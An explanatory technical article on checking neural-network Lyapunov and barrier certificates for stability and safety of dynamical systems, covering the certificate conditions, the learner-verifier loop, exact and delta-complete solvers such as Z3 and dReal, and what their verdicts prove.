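# Checking neural Lyapunov and barrier candidates over the reals

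## What must hold for a learned function to prove stability or safety?

A dynamical system is a state together with a rule for how that state changes over time. The state might be the angle and speed of a pendulum, or the position and velocity of a drone. Engineers usually want to know whether the system settles at a chosen resting point and whether it stays out of a dangerous set of states. Simulation can't answer either question, because there are infinitely many starting states and each trajectory runs forever.

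A certificate function assigns a number to each state. If that number satisfies a few inequalities at every state in a region, stability or safety follows without solving the equations of motion. The classical example for stability is the Lyapunov function, a kind of generalised energy that falls until the system comes to rest, and its counterpart for safety is the barrier function. Both are hard to find by hand, so researchers now train neural networks to find them. Training produces only a candidate, because it evaluates the inequalities at finitely many states and the theorems require them at all states. Someone still has to prove the inequalities over a continuum of real numbers.

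### Systems, equilibria and invariant sets

In continuous time, the system is a differential equation x′ = f(x), where the state x is a vector of n real numbers and the vector field f gives the velocity at each state. In discrete time, f gives the next state instead, so x(t+1) = f(x(t)). If the system has a controller, neural or otherwise, f includes it. The theory also assumes that f is locally Lipschitz, meaning that near any state, the values of f at two points differ by at most a constant times the distance between them. In continuous time, this gives each starting state exactly one trajectory.

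An equilibrium is a state that the system never leaves, so f(x) = 0 in continuous time and f(x) = x in discrete time. We can shift coordinates to put it at the origin. The origin is stable if, for every ε > 0, there is a δ > 0 such that trajectories starting within δ of the origin stay within ε of it forever. It is asymptotically stable if it is stable and trajectories that start close enough converge to it. Convergence alone does not guarantee stability, because trajectories could start arbitrarily close to the origin and still move far away before returning.

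A set of states is invariant if every trajectory that starts in it stays in it. Lyapunov and barrier certificates both work by exhibiting invariant sets.

### The Lyapunov conditions

Let D be a region containing the origin. A continuously differentiable function V is a Lyapunov function on D if

- V(0) = 0,
- V(x) > 0 at every other x in D,
- ∇V(x)·f(x) < 0 at every other x in D.

The quantity in the last line is the Lie derivative of V, the sum over i of ∂V/∂xᵢ times fᵢ(x). By the chain rule, it is the rate at which V changes along the trajectory. Computing it requires only the current state, so the method works without the trajectory. In discrete time, the decrease condition becomes V(f(x)) − V(x) < 0, and V need only be continuous. *Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems* (Bof, Carli and Schenato, 2018) gives the full proofs for that case.

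The proof uses a sub-level set, the states with V(x) ≤ c, where c is small enough that the set is closed, bounded and inside D. V never rises along a trajectory, so the set is invariant, and shrinking c gives stability. Along each trajectory in the set, V falls towards some limit L ≥ 0. If L were positive, the trajectory would stay in the shell L ≤ V(x) ≤ c, where V falls at least at some fixed positive rate, so V would eventually drop below L. Therefore L = 0, and the trajectory converges to the origin, the only point where V = 0.

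The strict inequality matters because, as *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022) states, replacing < 0 with ≤ 0 weakens the theorem's conclusion to plain stability. For example, a frictionless pendulum's energy never increases, yet the pendulum swings forever. Current papers use both signs, and *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) defines a "weak Lyapunov function" with ≤ 0, so it is worth checking the exact inequality before interpreting a tool's output.

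### The barrier conditions

Prajna and Jadbabaie, in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, introduced the safety counterpart in 2004. Let X₀ be the set of initial states and Xᵤ the set of unsafe ones. A continuously differentiable function B is a barrier function on D if

- B(x) ≤ 0 at every x in X₀,
- B(x) > 0 at every x in Xᵤ,
- ∇B(x)·f(x) < 0 at every x in D with B(x) = 0.

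Suppose a trajectory went from X₀ to Xᵤ inside D. B would go from at most zero to above zero, so there would be a last moment when B = 0, and B would be positive right after it. But B's rate of change at that moment is negative, which is a contradiction.

*A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models* (2023) uses this strict form. Other papers, including *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models* (Peruffo, Ahmed and Abate, 2020), require only that the Lie derivative be ≤ 0 where B = 0. As stated, that condition is too weak to prove safety. Take x′ = 1 and B(x) = x³, with initial states in [−2, −1] and unsafe states in [1, 2]. B is zero only at x = 0, where the gradient 3x² vanishes, so the Lie derivative is 0 and the condition holds. But the state moves steadily to the right and enters the unsafe set.

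There are two usual repairs. *Characterizing Safety* (2019) adds the requirement that the gradient be nonzero wherever the function is zero. Under that assumption the non-strict inequality is a case of Nagumo's theorem, by which a set is invariant if the vector field at each boundary point is tangent to the set or points into it. Dawson and colleagues instead impose ∇B(x)·f(x) ≤ −α(B(x)) at every state, where α is strictly increasing and α(0) = 0. The bad candidate x³ fails this immediately: for x > 0 the left side is positive and the right side negative. (Some authors also flip the sign of B, so that the safe side is where the function is positive.)

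In discrete time, it isn't enough to check B only where it equals zero, because a step can jump across the zero level without landing on it. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the condition B(f(x)) ≤ λB(x) at every state outside Xᵤ, for some constant λ between 0 and 1. If B(x) ≤ 0, x is not unsafe, so the condition applies and gives B(f(x)) ≤ λB(x) ≤ 0. By induction, a trajectory that starts where B ≤ 0 never enters Xᵤ.

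If V is a Lyapunov function, then V − c is a barrier function for any suitable level c. The converse fails because a barrier function requires only a surface that trajectories cannot cross outwards, and the system need not have an equilibrium.

### Tanh networks, ReLU networks and a scalar example

A feedforward network alternates affine maps (a weight matrix and an offset) with a fixed nonlinear activation applied to each coordinate. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, one of the two main activations in this field, is a smooth S-shaped curve between −1 and 1. A tanh network has a gradient everywhere, and its Lie derivative has an explicit formula, though a long one for a solver to handle.

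The other is ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Each ReLU neuron is off when its input is negative and on when it is positive. The system states that produce a given on/off pattern across all neurons form a polyhedron, called an activation region, on which the whole network is a single affine function. The gradient is therefore constant on each region, and the Lie derivative is a fixed weighted sum of the components of f. Yarbrough and colleagues give the example of an 8-neuron candidate in the plane that divides the square [−10, 10]² into 16 regions, and their check finds violations in ten of them. On the borders between regions, a ReLU network has kinks and no ordinary derivative, so the borders need separate treatment.

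A scalar system is enough to show most of what can go right and wrong:

x′ = −x + x³ = −x(1 − x²)

It has equilibria at 0, 1 and −1. Trajectories starting strictly between −1 and 1 converge to 0, and those starting beyond run off to infinity. Consider two candidates. One is V(x) = tanh(x)², a tanh neuron followed by a square. The other is the ReLU network V(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which is just |x|, with one activation region on each side of the origin. Both are zero at the origin and positive elsewhere. For x ≠ 0 their Lie derivatives are

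- for tanh(x)²: −2x·tanh(x)·(1 − tanh(x)²)·(1 − x²),
- for |x|: −|x|·(1 − x²).

Since x and tanh(x) have the same sign and tanh(x)² < 1, the sign of both Lie derivatives depends only on the factor 1 − x² for x ≠ 0. Along trajectories, both candidates therefore decrease for 0 < |x| < 1, are constant at |x| = 1, and increase for |x| > 1. Each is a Lyapunov function on D = [−0.9, 0.9] but not on [−1, 1]. Better training would not change this, because the velocity is zero at x = 1 and every differentiable function therefore has a Lie derivative of zero there.

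The same functions work as barriers. For initial states |x| ≤ 0.5 and unsafe states 0.95 ≤ |x| ≤ 1, one barrier is B(x) = |x| − 0.9. Its zero level set is the two points ±0.9, where the Lie derivative is −0.171.

### Why a low training loss proves nothing between the samples

*Neural Lyapunov Control* (Chang, Roohi and Gao, 2020) trains a candidate V by minimising the empirical Lyapunov risk. This is the average of max(0, −V(xᵢ)) + max(0, ∇V(xᵢ)·f(xᵢ)) over the sampled states xᵢ, plus V(0)². The first term penalises negative values of V, and the second penalises increases in V along trajectories. A true Lyapunov function has zero risk, but so does the constant function V = 0, which does not prove stability. This is one reason why *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks* (Abate, Ahmed and colleagues, 2020) trains towards a small margin, with V ≥ 0.01 and ∇V·f ≤ −0.01 at the samples.

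Satisfying the conditions with a margin at the samples does not guarantee that they hold at the states in between. The loss averages over finitely many points, but the theorem requires the conditions to hold even at the worst state in D. In the scalar example on [−1, 1], the conditions fail at exactly two points, which a uniform random sample hits with probability zero. The wider domain [−1.001, 1.001] contains states from which the system diverges, yet a batch of 1,000 uniform samples misses all of them about 37% of the time.

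The third barrier condition applies only on the surface B = 0, and practically no sample lies exactly on it. Peruffo and colleagues therefore penalise samples in a belt around the surface, where |B| is small. They found that training could then lower the loss by producing a candidate with no samples in the belt, so they changed the loss to reward samples inside the belt that satisfy the condition.

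Checking a finite set of samples can prove that a condition holds everywhere if we can bound how much the function varies between them. *The Lyapunov Neural Network* (Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2018) uses a constant L such that the one-step change V(f(x)) − V(x) varies by at most L per unit of distance. If every state lies within τ of some sample, and the change is below −Lτ at each sample, then the change is negative at every state. This method is sound, but the number of samples needed to cover a box grows exponentially with the dimension, and a loose estimate of L requires an even finer grid.

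### The falsification query and the learner-verifier loop

The alternative is to hand the question to a solver. The Lyapunov conditions are a "for all" statement, and solvers are generally better at "there exists", so the standard move is to negate them:

there is an x in D with x ≠ 0 such that V(x) ≤ 0 or ∇V(x)·f(x) ≥ 0.

This is the falsification query. The network's weights are constants in it, and the only unknown is the state. A solution is a counterexample, and if a solver proves that none exists, the candidate is a certificate on D. (The remaining condition, V(0) = 0, takes one evaluation to check, or holds by construction if the network has no offsets and its activation maps 0 to 0.) Abate and colleagues split the query at the "or" and send the two halves to the solver separately, since a solution to either is enough to reject the candidate. For the candidate |x| on [−1, 1], the query's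 only solutions are 1 and −1, and on [−0.9, 0.9] it has none.

For a barrier function, the negation has three parts. The solver searches for an initial state with B(x) > 0, an unsafe state with B(x) ≤ 0, or a state in D with B(x) = 0 and ∇B(x)·f(x) ≥ 0. Peruffo and colleagues use ∇B(x)·f(x) > 0 in the last part to match their weaker condition, so their check would accept the candidate x³. For discrete-time systems, the one-step conditions replace the Lie derivative.

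Counterexamples are also useful for training, in a loop called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. A learner trains a candidate on the current samples, and a verifier solves the falsification query. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the loop adds that state to the samples and resumes training; otherwise it stops with a certificate. The learner can use any heuristic, because correctness depends only on the verifier's "no solution" result.

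Abate and colleagues work through a planar example, x′ = −x + xy and y′ = −y, on a disc of radius 100. Their network has two hidden neurons that square their inputs. The first candidate satisfies the conditions at every random sample, but the solver finds a state where they fail. After retraining, the second candidate fails at a different state, and the third passes. In practice they also add 20 random points around each counterexample to the training data, because otherwise the learner tends to fix that one state and the next violation appears right beside it. The loop is not guaranteed to end, and a run that times out does not settle whether the system is stable.

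### From the 1990s to the present

Long and Bayoumi proposed neural Lyapunov functions for control in 1993, and Prokhorov proposed them for stability analysis in 1994. According to Dawson and colleagues, Serpen first framed the search as minimising a loss in 2005 but did not show a learned function, and Noroozi and colleagues demonstrated one on two- and three-dimensional systems in 2008. None of this work included a formal check over all states.

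The loop between learner and verifier came from program synthesis, where Solar-Lezama and colleagues used it in 2006. By 2014, Kapinski and colleagues were applying it to Lyapunov functions built from a fixed set of basis functions. In work that first appeared in 2019, Chang and colleagues used a neural network as the learner, trained a controller along with it, and used the solver dReal as the verifier. In 2020, Abate and colleagues replaced dReal with an exact solver for polynomial networks, and Peruffo and colleagues extended the loop to barrier functions. Mixed-integer programming for ReLU networks followed soon after.

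The method has since spread to other properties and settings. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes versions for random systems and for proving that programs terminate. Lv and colleagues start from a certified barrier function and repair it locally when a new obstacle appears after deployment. The repair succeeded on all four of their benchmarks, each with five new obstacles, while retraining from scratch failed in most cases. *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks* (Liu, 2026) proves that, for a broad class of systems, a suitable tanh-based network can certify any compact part of the region of attraction, the set of starting states from which the system converges. Because this proves only that such a network exists, each trained network still needs its own check.

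The loop has barely changed since Chang and colleagues used it in 2019. Yarbrough and colleagues still train on samples, query a verifier and feed counterexamples back into training. Most of the development has been in the verifier.

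## How can a solver decide a claim about every real state?

A solver can settle a falsification query in two ways. Algebra gives exact answers but only works for polynomials. Bounding the functions over whole boxes of states works for almost any function, but only up to a numerical tolerance. Certificate tools use both methods, and the choice depends mostly on the network's activation function and the model.

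### Exact answers for polynomials

In the earlier example, the scalar system is x′ = −x + x³ and the candidate is V(x) = |x|. The gradient of V is 1 for positive x, so a solution to the decrease part of the falsification query is an x in [0.1, 0.9] with −x + x³ ≥ 0. The polynomial's only roots are the equilibria −1, 0 and 1. A continuous function can't change sign without passing through zero, so the polynomial has the same sign everywhere between 0 and 1, and one evaluation is enough to find it. At x = 1/2 the polynomial equals −3/8, so it is negative on the whole interval and this part of the query has no solution.

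Tarski showed in 1948 that an algorithm can decide every statement about real numbers built from polynomials, inequalities, logical connectives and the quantifiers "for all" and "there exists". Collins's cylindrical algebraic decomposition, from 1975, does this by cutting the space into finitely many cells on which no polynomial in the statement changes sign, then testing one point in each cell.

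Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Decidability over the Reals*, point out that eliminating quantifiers takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, even for linear formulas, which means growth like 2 to the power 2ⁿ. The falsification query is easier than the worst case because it contains only "there exists" quantifiers, but cell decomposition still slows down sharply as the number of variables and the degree increase.

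Adding the sine function makes things much worse. Zuliani, in *Nonlinear Real Arithmetic and δ-Satisfiability*, gives a short example:

sin²(πx) + sin²(πy) + sin²(πz) = 0 and x³ + y³ = z³.

A sum of squares is zero only if each square is zero, so the first equation forces x, y and z to be integers. Any polynomial equation can replace the second one. A solver for such formulas could therefore decide whether an arbitrary polynomial equation has an integer solution, and no algorithm can do that. This argument needs variables that range over all the integers. In 2012 Gao and colleagues listed the case of bounded variables with sine as an open question, though they thought this case was plausibly undecidable too.

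### Keeping the query polynomial

If the activation function, the vector field and the description of the domain are all polynomial, then V and its Lie derivative are too, and the query is a formula in Tarski's theory. Abate and colleagues rely on this with their squaring neurons and check the query with Z3, a solver for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT). An SMT solver combines a search over the logical structure of a formula with a procedure for the mathematics in it, which in this case is polynomial arithmetic over the reals.

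Their planar example, x′ = −x + xy and y′ = −y on a disc of radius 100, shows what such a query looks like. Their two-neuron network, with output weights of 1, computes V = (w₁x + w₂y)² + (w₃x + w₄y)². The weights 1, 0, 0 and 50, for instance, give V = x² + 2500y², with Lie derivative

2x²(y − 1) − 5000y².

This choice of weights can be checked by hand. Since (y − 2)² ≥ 0, y − 1 is at most y²/4, so the first term is at most x²y²/2. When y ≠ 0, x² is less than 10,000 on the disc, so the first term is less than 5000y². When y = 0 and x ≠ 0, the Lie derivative is −2x². The Lie derivative is therefore negative everywhere on the disc except at the origin, but the margin can be thin. At y = 2 and x² = 9996, on the edge of the disc, the derivative is 19,992 − 20,000 = −8. Exact arithmetic can handle this margin, and it can also handle the small neighbourhood of the origin that numerical solvers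 usually have to leave out.

Polynomial certificates have limits. On a disc of radius r, a function of the form x² + by² needs b to be about r²/4, so no single b works on the whole plane. No polynomial of any degree works there either, even though the system is globally asymptotically stable. Depth also adds computation, because each extra layer of squaring neurons doubles the degree of V. Some models are outside the polynomial theory whatever activation the network uses. A pendulum's equations, for example, contain a sine, so the Lie derivative is not a polynomial.

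Fossil, a certificate-synthesis tool, therefore supports two solvers. As Edwards, Peruffo and Abate (2023) explain in *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models via Certificate Synthesis*, it can use Z3 for polynomial queries, and dReal for those with trigonometric or exponential terms, including tanh and sigmoid networks. Before either solver runs, Fossil rounds the network's weights, because training often leaves awkward coefficients of around 10⁻⁸ that slow the solver down. This is safe because the rounding comes first. The solver checks the rounded function, and the rounded function is the certificate. (It would not be safe to check the rounded function and then deploy the original network as if it were the one with the proof.)

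### Why tanh is different

The definition of tanh uses the exponential function: tanh(x) = (eˣ − e⁻ˣ)/(eˣ + e⁻ˣ). Tarski asked whether an algorithm can decide every statement about the reals that uses addition, multiplication, order and eˣ. His question had been open since the 1950s and was still open in 2023, when Isac, Zohar and colleagues proved in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* that it is equivalent to whether an algorithm can verify all networks that use ReLU, tanh, the sigmoid eˣ/(eˣ + 1), and the less common activation NLReLU, ln(ReLU(x) + 1).

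One direction is easy. Replace each y = tanh(x) with the equation (eˣ + e⁻ˣ)·y = eˣ − e⁻ˣ, do the same for the other activations, and the network query becomes a statement about exponentials. The other direction has to recover multiplication and exponentials from networks, which only multiply by constants. The key is an identity for 0 < x < 1:

sigmoid⁻¹(x) − 2·tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x) = ln(x).

A query can express the inverse of the sigmoid by introducing an unknown a and requiring sigmoid(a) = x, so the identity lets it express logarithms. It can then use logarithms to express products, because ln(u) + ln(v) = ln(uv).

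This does not prove that tanh networks are undecidable, because the harder direction relies on NLReLU, which few networks use. Isac and colleagues say they would like to remove that requirement. *Verisig* (2018) proves decidability for sigmoid networks with a single hidden layer, under mild assumptions, and notes that similar results hold for tanh. Those results are about a network's outputs, but a Lie derivative also multiplies the network's gradient by f. In practice, people who want a tanh certificate use a solver with a tolerance.

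### What a tolerance makes possible

A construction from Gao and colleagues shows why a tolerance helps. For a given computer program, let a be the sum of 2⁻ᵗ over every t such that the program has halted by step t. If the program halts at step T, then a = 2¹⁻ᵀ, and if it never halts, a = 0. We can compute a to any precision by running the program for long enough. But deciding whether a is exactly zero means deciding whether the program ever halts, which no algorithm can do for all programs. So if a query may contain arbitrary computable numbers, it can be undecidable even without variables.

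In a relaxed version of the question, the solver may answer either "a is not zero" or "a is within 0.001 of zero", and may give either answer if both are true. Running the program for a dozen steps is then enough to find a correct answer.

Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, turn this into a general method. They first rewrite every constraint as an equation. For example, g(x) ≥ 0 becomes g(x) − v = 0, where v is a new variable that can't be negative. The delta-weakening then replaces each equation f = 0 with |f| ≤ δ, for a positive rational δ that the user chooses. The solver must return "unsat" if the weakening has no solution and "delta-sat" if the original query has one. If only the weakening has a solution, it may return either. An "unsat" answer therefore always means that the original query has no solution.

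They proved that this relaxed problem is decidable whenever each variable has a bounded range and the functions are computable. A function is computable in this sense if a program can approximate its value to any requested precision, given a good enough approximation of its input. Computable functions include polynomials, exponentials, sine, absolute value, minimum, maximum, and anything composed from them, such as tanh and ReLU networks. Solutions of Lipschitz-continuous differential equations are also computable. Every computable function is continuous, so the gradient of a ReLU network, which jumps between activation regions, is computable only when restricted to a single region.

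The proof uses a grid:

1. Choose a grid fine enough that every state in the box is close to some grid point, and that no function in the query changes by more than δ/4 between the two.
2. Compute each function at each grid point, with an error below δ/8.
3. At each grid point, treat an equation as satisfied if the computed value is below δ/2 in size.
4. If all the constraints pass at some grid point, return "delta-sat". Otherwise return "unsat".

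If any grid point passes, the true values there are below δ/2 + δ/8 = 5δ/8, so the weakening has a solution. If every grid point fails, each has some constraint whose true value is at least δ/2 − δ/8 = 3δ/8 in size. That value changes by at most δ/4 between the grid point and any nearby state, so it stays at least δ/8 away from zero. Since every state is near a grid point, the original query has no solution. This extends the idea behind the Lipschitz covering of Richards and colleagues to formulas with many constraints and to functions without a Lipschitz constant.

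This algorithm is impractical. For −x + x³ on [0.1, 0.9], the slope is at most 1.43 in absolute value, so δ = 0.001 requires a spacing of about 0.000175, or roughly 4,600 points, ignoring the extra variable v. Six variables at the same spacing would require about 10²² points.

The grid does bound the difficulty, however. A grid point takes only a modest number of digits to write down, so a computer can quickly check a correct guess. That puts the problem in the class NP for functions such as polynomials, exponentials and sine, provided there is a limit on how deeply the formulas nest them. It is NP-complete because Boolean satisfiability translates into it, with two separate ranges of a real variable standing for true and false. Exact verification of ReLU networks is also NP-complete. If the query contains solutions of Lipschitz-continuous differential equations, the relaxed problem can be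 PSPACE-complete, which is believed to be harder, because computing those solutions can already be that hard. This doesn't apply to Lyapunov and barrier queries, because they contain no such solutions.

### Why the variables need bounds

The grid proof needs bounded ranges for two reasons. First, a grid with fixed spacing covers a bounded box with finitely many points. Second, for any continuous function on a closed, bounded box, a single spacing can keep the change between neighboring points within a given tolerance throughout the box. On an unbounded range, a function such as x³ needs an ever finer grid as x grows.

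Without bounds on the variables, even the relaxed problem is undecidable. Suppose we look for an x with a·x = 1, where a is the number from the halting example. If the program halts at step T, then x = 2ᵀ⁻¹ is a solution. If it never halts, a·x is 0 for every x, which differs from 1 by more than any δ below 1. A solver for the relaxed problem would therefore decide whether programs halt. If we restrict x to [0, u], a solution exists only if T is at most 1 + log₂(u), so the solver can run the program for that many steps and check whether it halts.

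The verification domain for a certificate therefore has to be bounded, because a solver of this kind can't guarantee an answer over an unbounded state space.

### How dReal searches

dReal, which Gao, Kong and Clarke developed, replaces the uniform grid with boxes of different sizes. It spends little effort where the constraints clearly fail and more where they nearly hold.

The outer layer of dReal is a Boolean search. It treats each inequality as a true-or-false symbol, and a Boolean satisfiability solver picks a combination of inequalities that would make the whole formula true. For the Lyapunov query, the solver picks either V(x) ≤ 0 or ∇V(x)·f(x) ≥ 0, together with the limits of the domain. The inner layer then looks for real numbers that satisfy the chosen inequalities. If there are none, the Boolean solver picks another combination. If no combinations remain, dReal returns "unsat".

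The inner layer computes with intervals. Given a range for each variable, it finds an interval that is certain to contain every value of a function. The rules for addition and multiplication are

- [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d],
- [a, b]·[c, d] runs from the smallest to the largest of ac, ad, bc and bd.

For an increasing function such as tanh, the solver only evaluates the two ends of the input interval. It stores interval endpoints as floating-point numbers and rounds them outwards so that each interval contains every true value. If the interval for −x + x³ lies entirely below zero, no state in the box satisfies −x + x³ ≥ 0, and the solver can discard the box.

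The solver can also use a constraint to shrink a box, which is called pruning. Gao and colleagues give the example x − y² = 0 with x in [1, 2] and y in [0, 4]. If y were in [2, 4], then y² would be in [4, 16] and x − y² would be in [−15, −2], which doesn't contain zero. So the solver can shrink y's range to [0, 2]. Shrinking one variable's range often lets another constraint shrink a second variable's range, and so on, which is why the method is called interval constraint propagation.

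Gao, Kong and Clarke, in *Satisfiability Modulo ODEs*, put these pieces together in a loop. It starts with a stack that holds only the full domain box:

1. Take a box from the stack.
2. Prune it with each constraint in turn until no constraint shrinks it any further.
3. If nothing is left, go on to the next box.
4. If the interval for some constraint is still at least δ wide, cut the box in two along one variable and put both halves on the stack.
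5. Otherwise, stop and return "delta-sat".

If the stack runs empty, the loop returns "unsat".

Gao and colleagues prove that the loop solves the relaxed problem if and only if pruning meets three conditions: it never enlarges a box, it never removes a true solution, and any box it leaves still has zero in the interval for the constraint. An "unsat" answer depends on the second condition, because removing a true solution could produce a false proof. Without the third, a "delta-sat" answer could be wrong. For the constraint x² + 1 = 0, pruning could reduce [−1, 1] to the single point 1, and the solver would report a near-solution where the left side is 2.

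### A refutation in five boxes

We can now refute "x in [0.1, 0.9] and −x + x³ ≥ 0" with intervals instead of roots. We leave out pruning to keep the arithmetic easy to follow, and use only evaluation and splitting at the midpoint. For positive x, we can easily bound −x and x³ using the ends of the box.

| Box for x | −x | x³ | −x + x³ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0.1, 0.9] | [−0.9, −0.1] | [0.001, 0.729] | [−0.899, 0.629] | split |
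| [0.1, 0.5] | [−0.5, −0.1] | [0.001, 0.125] | [−0.499, 0.025] | split |
| [0.1, 0.3] | [−0.3, −0.1] | [0.001, 0.027] | [−0.299, −0.073] | refuted |
| [0.3, 0.5] | [−0.5, −0.3] | [0.027, 0.125] | [−0.473, −0.175] | refuted |
| [0.5, 0.9] | [−0.9, −0.5] | [0.125, 0.729] | [−0.775, 0.229] | split |
| [0.5, 0.7] | [−0.7, −0.5] | [0.125, 0.343] | [−0.575, −0.157] | refuted |
| [0.7, 0.9] | [−0.9, −0.7] | [0.343, 0.729] | [−0.557, 0.029] | split |
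| [0.7, 0.8] | [−0.8, −0.7] | [0.343, 0.512] | [−0.457, −0.188] | refuted |
| [0.8, 0.9] | [−0.9, −0.8] | [0.512, 0.729] | [−0.388, −0.071] | refuted |

The five refuted boxes cover [0.1, 0.9], and the upper end of the last interval is negative in each. So −x + x³ is negative at every real number in [0.1, 0.9], and V = |x| decreases there. The mirrored calculation covers [−0.9, −0.1]. The other half of the query, V(x) ≤ 0, takes one evaluation to refute on each side, because |x| is at least 0.1.

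With pruning, this query needs no splitting. The constraint is equivalent to x ≤ x³. Since x is at most 0.9, x³ is at most 0.729, so x is too. Then x³ is at most 0.388, so x is too. One more round gives x ≤ 0.059, which contradicts x ≥ 0.1, so the box contains no solution.

### Why repeated variables loosen the intervals

On the box [0.1, 0.5], the true values of −x + x³ run from −0.375 to −0.099. Interval arithmetic gave the wider range [−0.499, 0.025], and the solver had to split the box only because of this overestimate. The range is too wide because interval arithmetic treats each occurrence of a variable as if it could vary independently. The upper end 0.025, for example, is −0.1 + 0.125, which uses x = 0.1 in the first term and x = 0.5 in the second.

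The way we write an expression therefore affects the result. In the factored form −x(1 − x²), the full box [0.1, 0.9] gives 1 − x² in [0.19, 0.99], so the product is in [−0.891, −0.019]. This refutes the query in one evaluation. The factored form still contains x twice, so the range is an overestimate, but it stays negative because each factor has a fixed sign on the box.

A neural network usually has no such convenient form. In a tanh network with one hidden layer, the gradient is a weighted sum of terms 1 − tanh²(z), one for each neuron, where z is the neuron's input. Each z can depend on every state variable, so each variable can appear 100 times in the gradient of a 100-neuron network, and it appears again in the vector field. With more layers, each z is a tanh expression that contains the whole state.

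A network with two neurons is enough to show the effect. Edwards and colleagues use the function tanh(2 − 2x) − 3·tanh(1 − x) + 3/2 to illustrate SMT solving. Its derivative is

−2(1 − tanh²(2 − 2x)) + 3(1 − tanh²(1 − x)).

For x in [0, 1], the true values of this derivative lie between 1 and about 1.53. Interval arithmetic bounds the first term by [−2, −0.14] and the second by [1.26, 3], which add up to [−0.74, 2.86]. This interval includes negative numbers, so it doesn't prove that the derivative is positive. The bound is loose because the two terms grow and shrink in size together and partly cancel, but interval arithmetic bounds each one separately.

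Splitting [0, 1] in half resolves this example, because the lower end of the computed interval is positive on each half. In general, the width of this interval is proportional to the width of the box, with some factor c. But c adds up the sensitivities of all the terms without cancellation, so it tends to grow with the number of neurons and the size of their weights. If the Lie derivative stays below zero by a margin m, the solver can refute boxes of width about m/c. Covering an n-dimensional unit box takes about (c/m)ⁿ boxes of that size. Pruning and uneven splitting can greatly reduce this number, but a tanh candidate with many neurons and a thin margin can still keep the solver splitting for a very long time, even if the candidate is correct.

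## What do the answers "unsatisfiable" and "delta-satisfiable" prove?

An "unsat" answer from dReal proves that no state in the searched domain violates the certificate's conditions. "Delta-sat" proves only that some state comes within delta of violating them, so a valid candidate can get this answer too. How often that happens depends on delta and on the scale of V.

### What the weakening does to an inequality

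In the equation form that Gao and colleagues use, the weakening of g(x) ≥ 0 is |g(x) − v| ≤ δ. The extra variable v, called a slack variable, ranges from 0 to some number above the largest value of g on the domain. At a given state, some v satisfies this constraint exactly when g(x) ≥ −δ:

- If |g(x) − v| ≤ δ, then g(x) ≥ v − δ ≥ −δ, because v can't be negative.
- If g(x) ≥ −δ, take v = g(x) when g(x) is positive and v = 0 otherwise. The difference is then at most δ.

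So g ≥ 0 becomes g ≥ −δ. For a strict inequality g > 0, v must be positive, and the same argument gives g > −δ. *Revisiting the Complexity of Stability of Continuous and Hybrid Systems* (2014) defines the weakening this way directly, without slack variables.

In the Lyapunov query, "V(x) ≤ 0 or ∇V(x)·f(x) ≥ 0" becomes "V(x) ≤ δ or ∇V(x)·f(x) ≥ −δ". In the barrier query, "B(x) = 0 and ∇B(x)·f(x) ≥ 0" becomes "|B(x)| ≤ δ and ∇B(x)·f(x) ≥ −δ", so the search covers the surface B(x) = 0 and a thin band around it.

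The weakening doesn't change the ranges of the variables, but it relaxes any domain limit written as a constraint. For example, Chang and colleagues exclude a small ball around the origin, for reasons the next section explains, by requiring the squared distance from the origin to be at least ε. The weakened constraint requires only ε − δ. If δ were as large as ε, the weakened query would include the origin, where V = 0, and the solver could reject every candidate. They therefore choose δ much smaller than ε.

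### Which answer the solver must give

Gao and colleagues show how to compress a whole query into a single number, by replacing "or" with a maximum, "and" with a minimum, and "there is an x in D" with a maximum over D. Take the Lyapunov query on a closed, bounded region D that leaves out the origin. With the sign flipped, the number is

m = the minimum over D of the smaller of V(x) and −∇V(x)·f(x).

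The query has a solution exactly when the certificate's margin m is at most 0, and the δ-weakened query has one exactly when m is at most δ.

| Margin | Do the conditions hold on D? | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| m ≤ 0 | no | delta-sat |
| 0 < m ≤ δ | yes | unsat or delta-sat |
| m > δ | yes | unsat |

A candidate that gets "unsat" is therefore valid whatever the value of δ, assuming the solver is implemented correctly, since a bug could produce a false "unsat". A larger δ only moves more candidates into the middle row, where the solver may reject a valid candidate.

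### Why the solver needs the negated claim

The guarantee depends on asking the solver for a violation of the Lyapunov conditions. If someone instead asks for a state where V(x) > 0 and ∇V(x)·f(x) < 0, a "delta-sat" answer shows only that one state roughly satisfies the conditions, which is almost no information.

Adding "for all x" to the question doesn't fix this. The theory of Gao and colleagues also covers "for all" statements, but one possible answer is that the weakened statement is true. Here the weakened statement is that V(x) > −δ and ∇V(x)·f(x) < δ at every state. The constant function V = 0 satisfies both conditions for every system, stable or not. With δ = 0.001, so does V = |x| for the scalar system x′ = −x + x³ on [0.1, 1.0004]. The Lie derivative of V never exceeds about 0.0008 on that interval, yet trajectories that start above 1 diverge to infinity.

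Negating the claim turns the relaxation around. The weakened falsification query has no solution exactly when V(x) > δ and ∇V(x)·f(x) < −δ throughout D, which is a stricter claim than the original. The tolerance can then make the test harder to pass, but never easier. (Conditions that mix "for all" with "there exists", as when the control input is left open, need more care.)

*LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists accepting delta-sat verdicts among the ways existing benchmarks compromise the conditions they are meant to check. On a falsification query, such a verdict is no evidence for the candidate, because the constant V = 0 always receives it.

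### A valid certificate that the solver may reject

On [0.1, 0.9999], V = |x| satisfies both conditions for the scalar system. Its Lie derivative, −x(1 − x²), is negative throughout the interval but only about −0.0002 at the right end. Because this margin is smaller than dReal's default precision of 0.001, dReal can correctly return either "unsatisfiable" or "delta-satisfiable".

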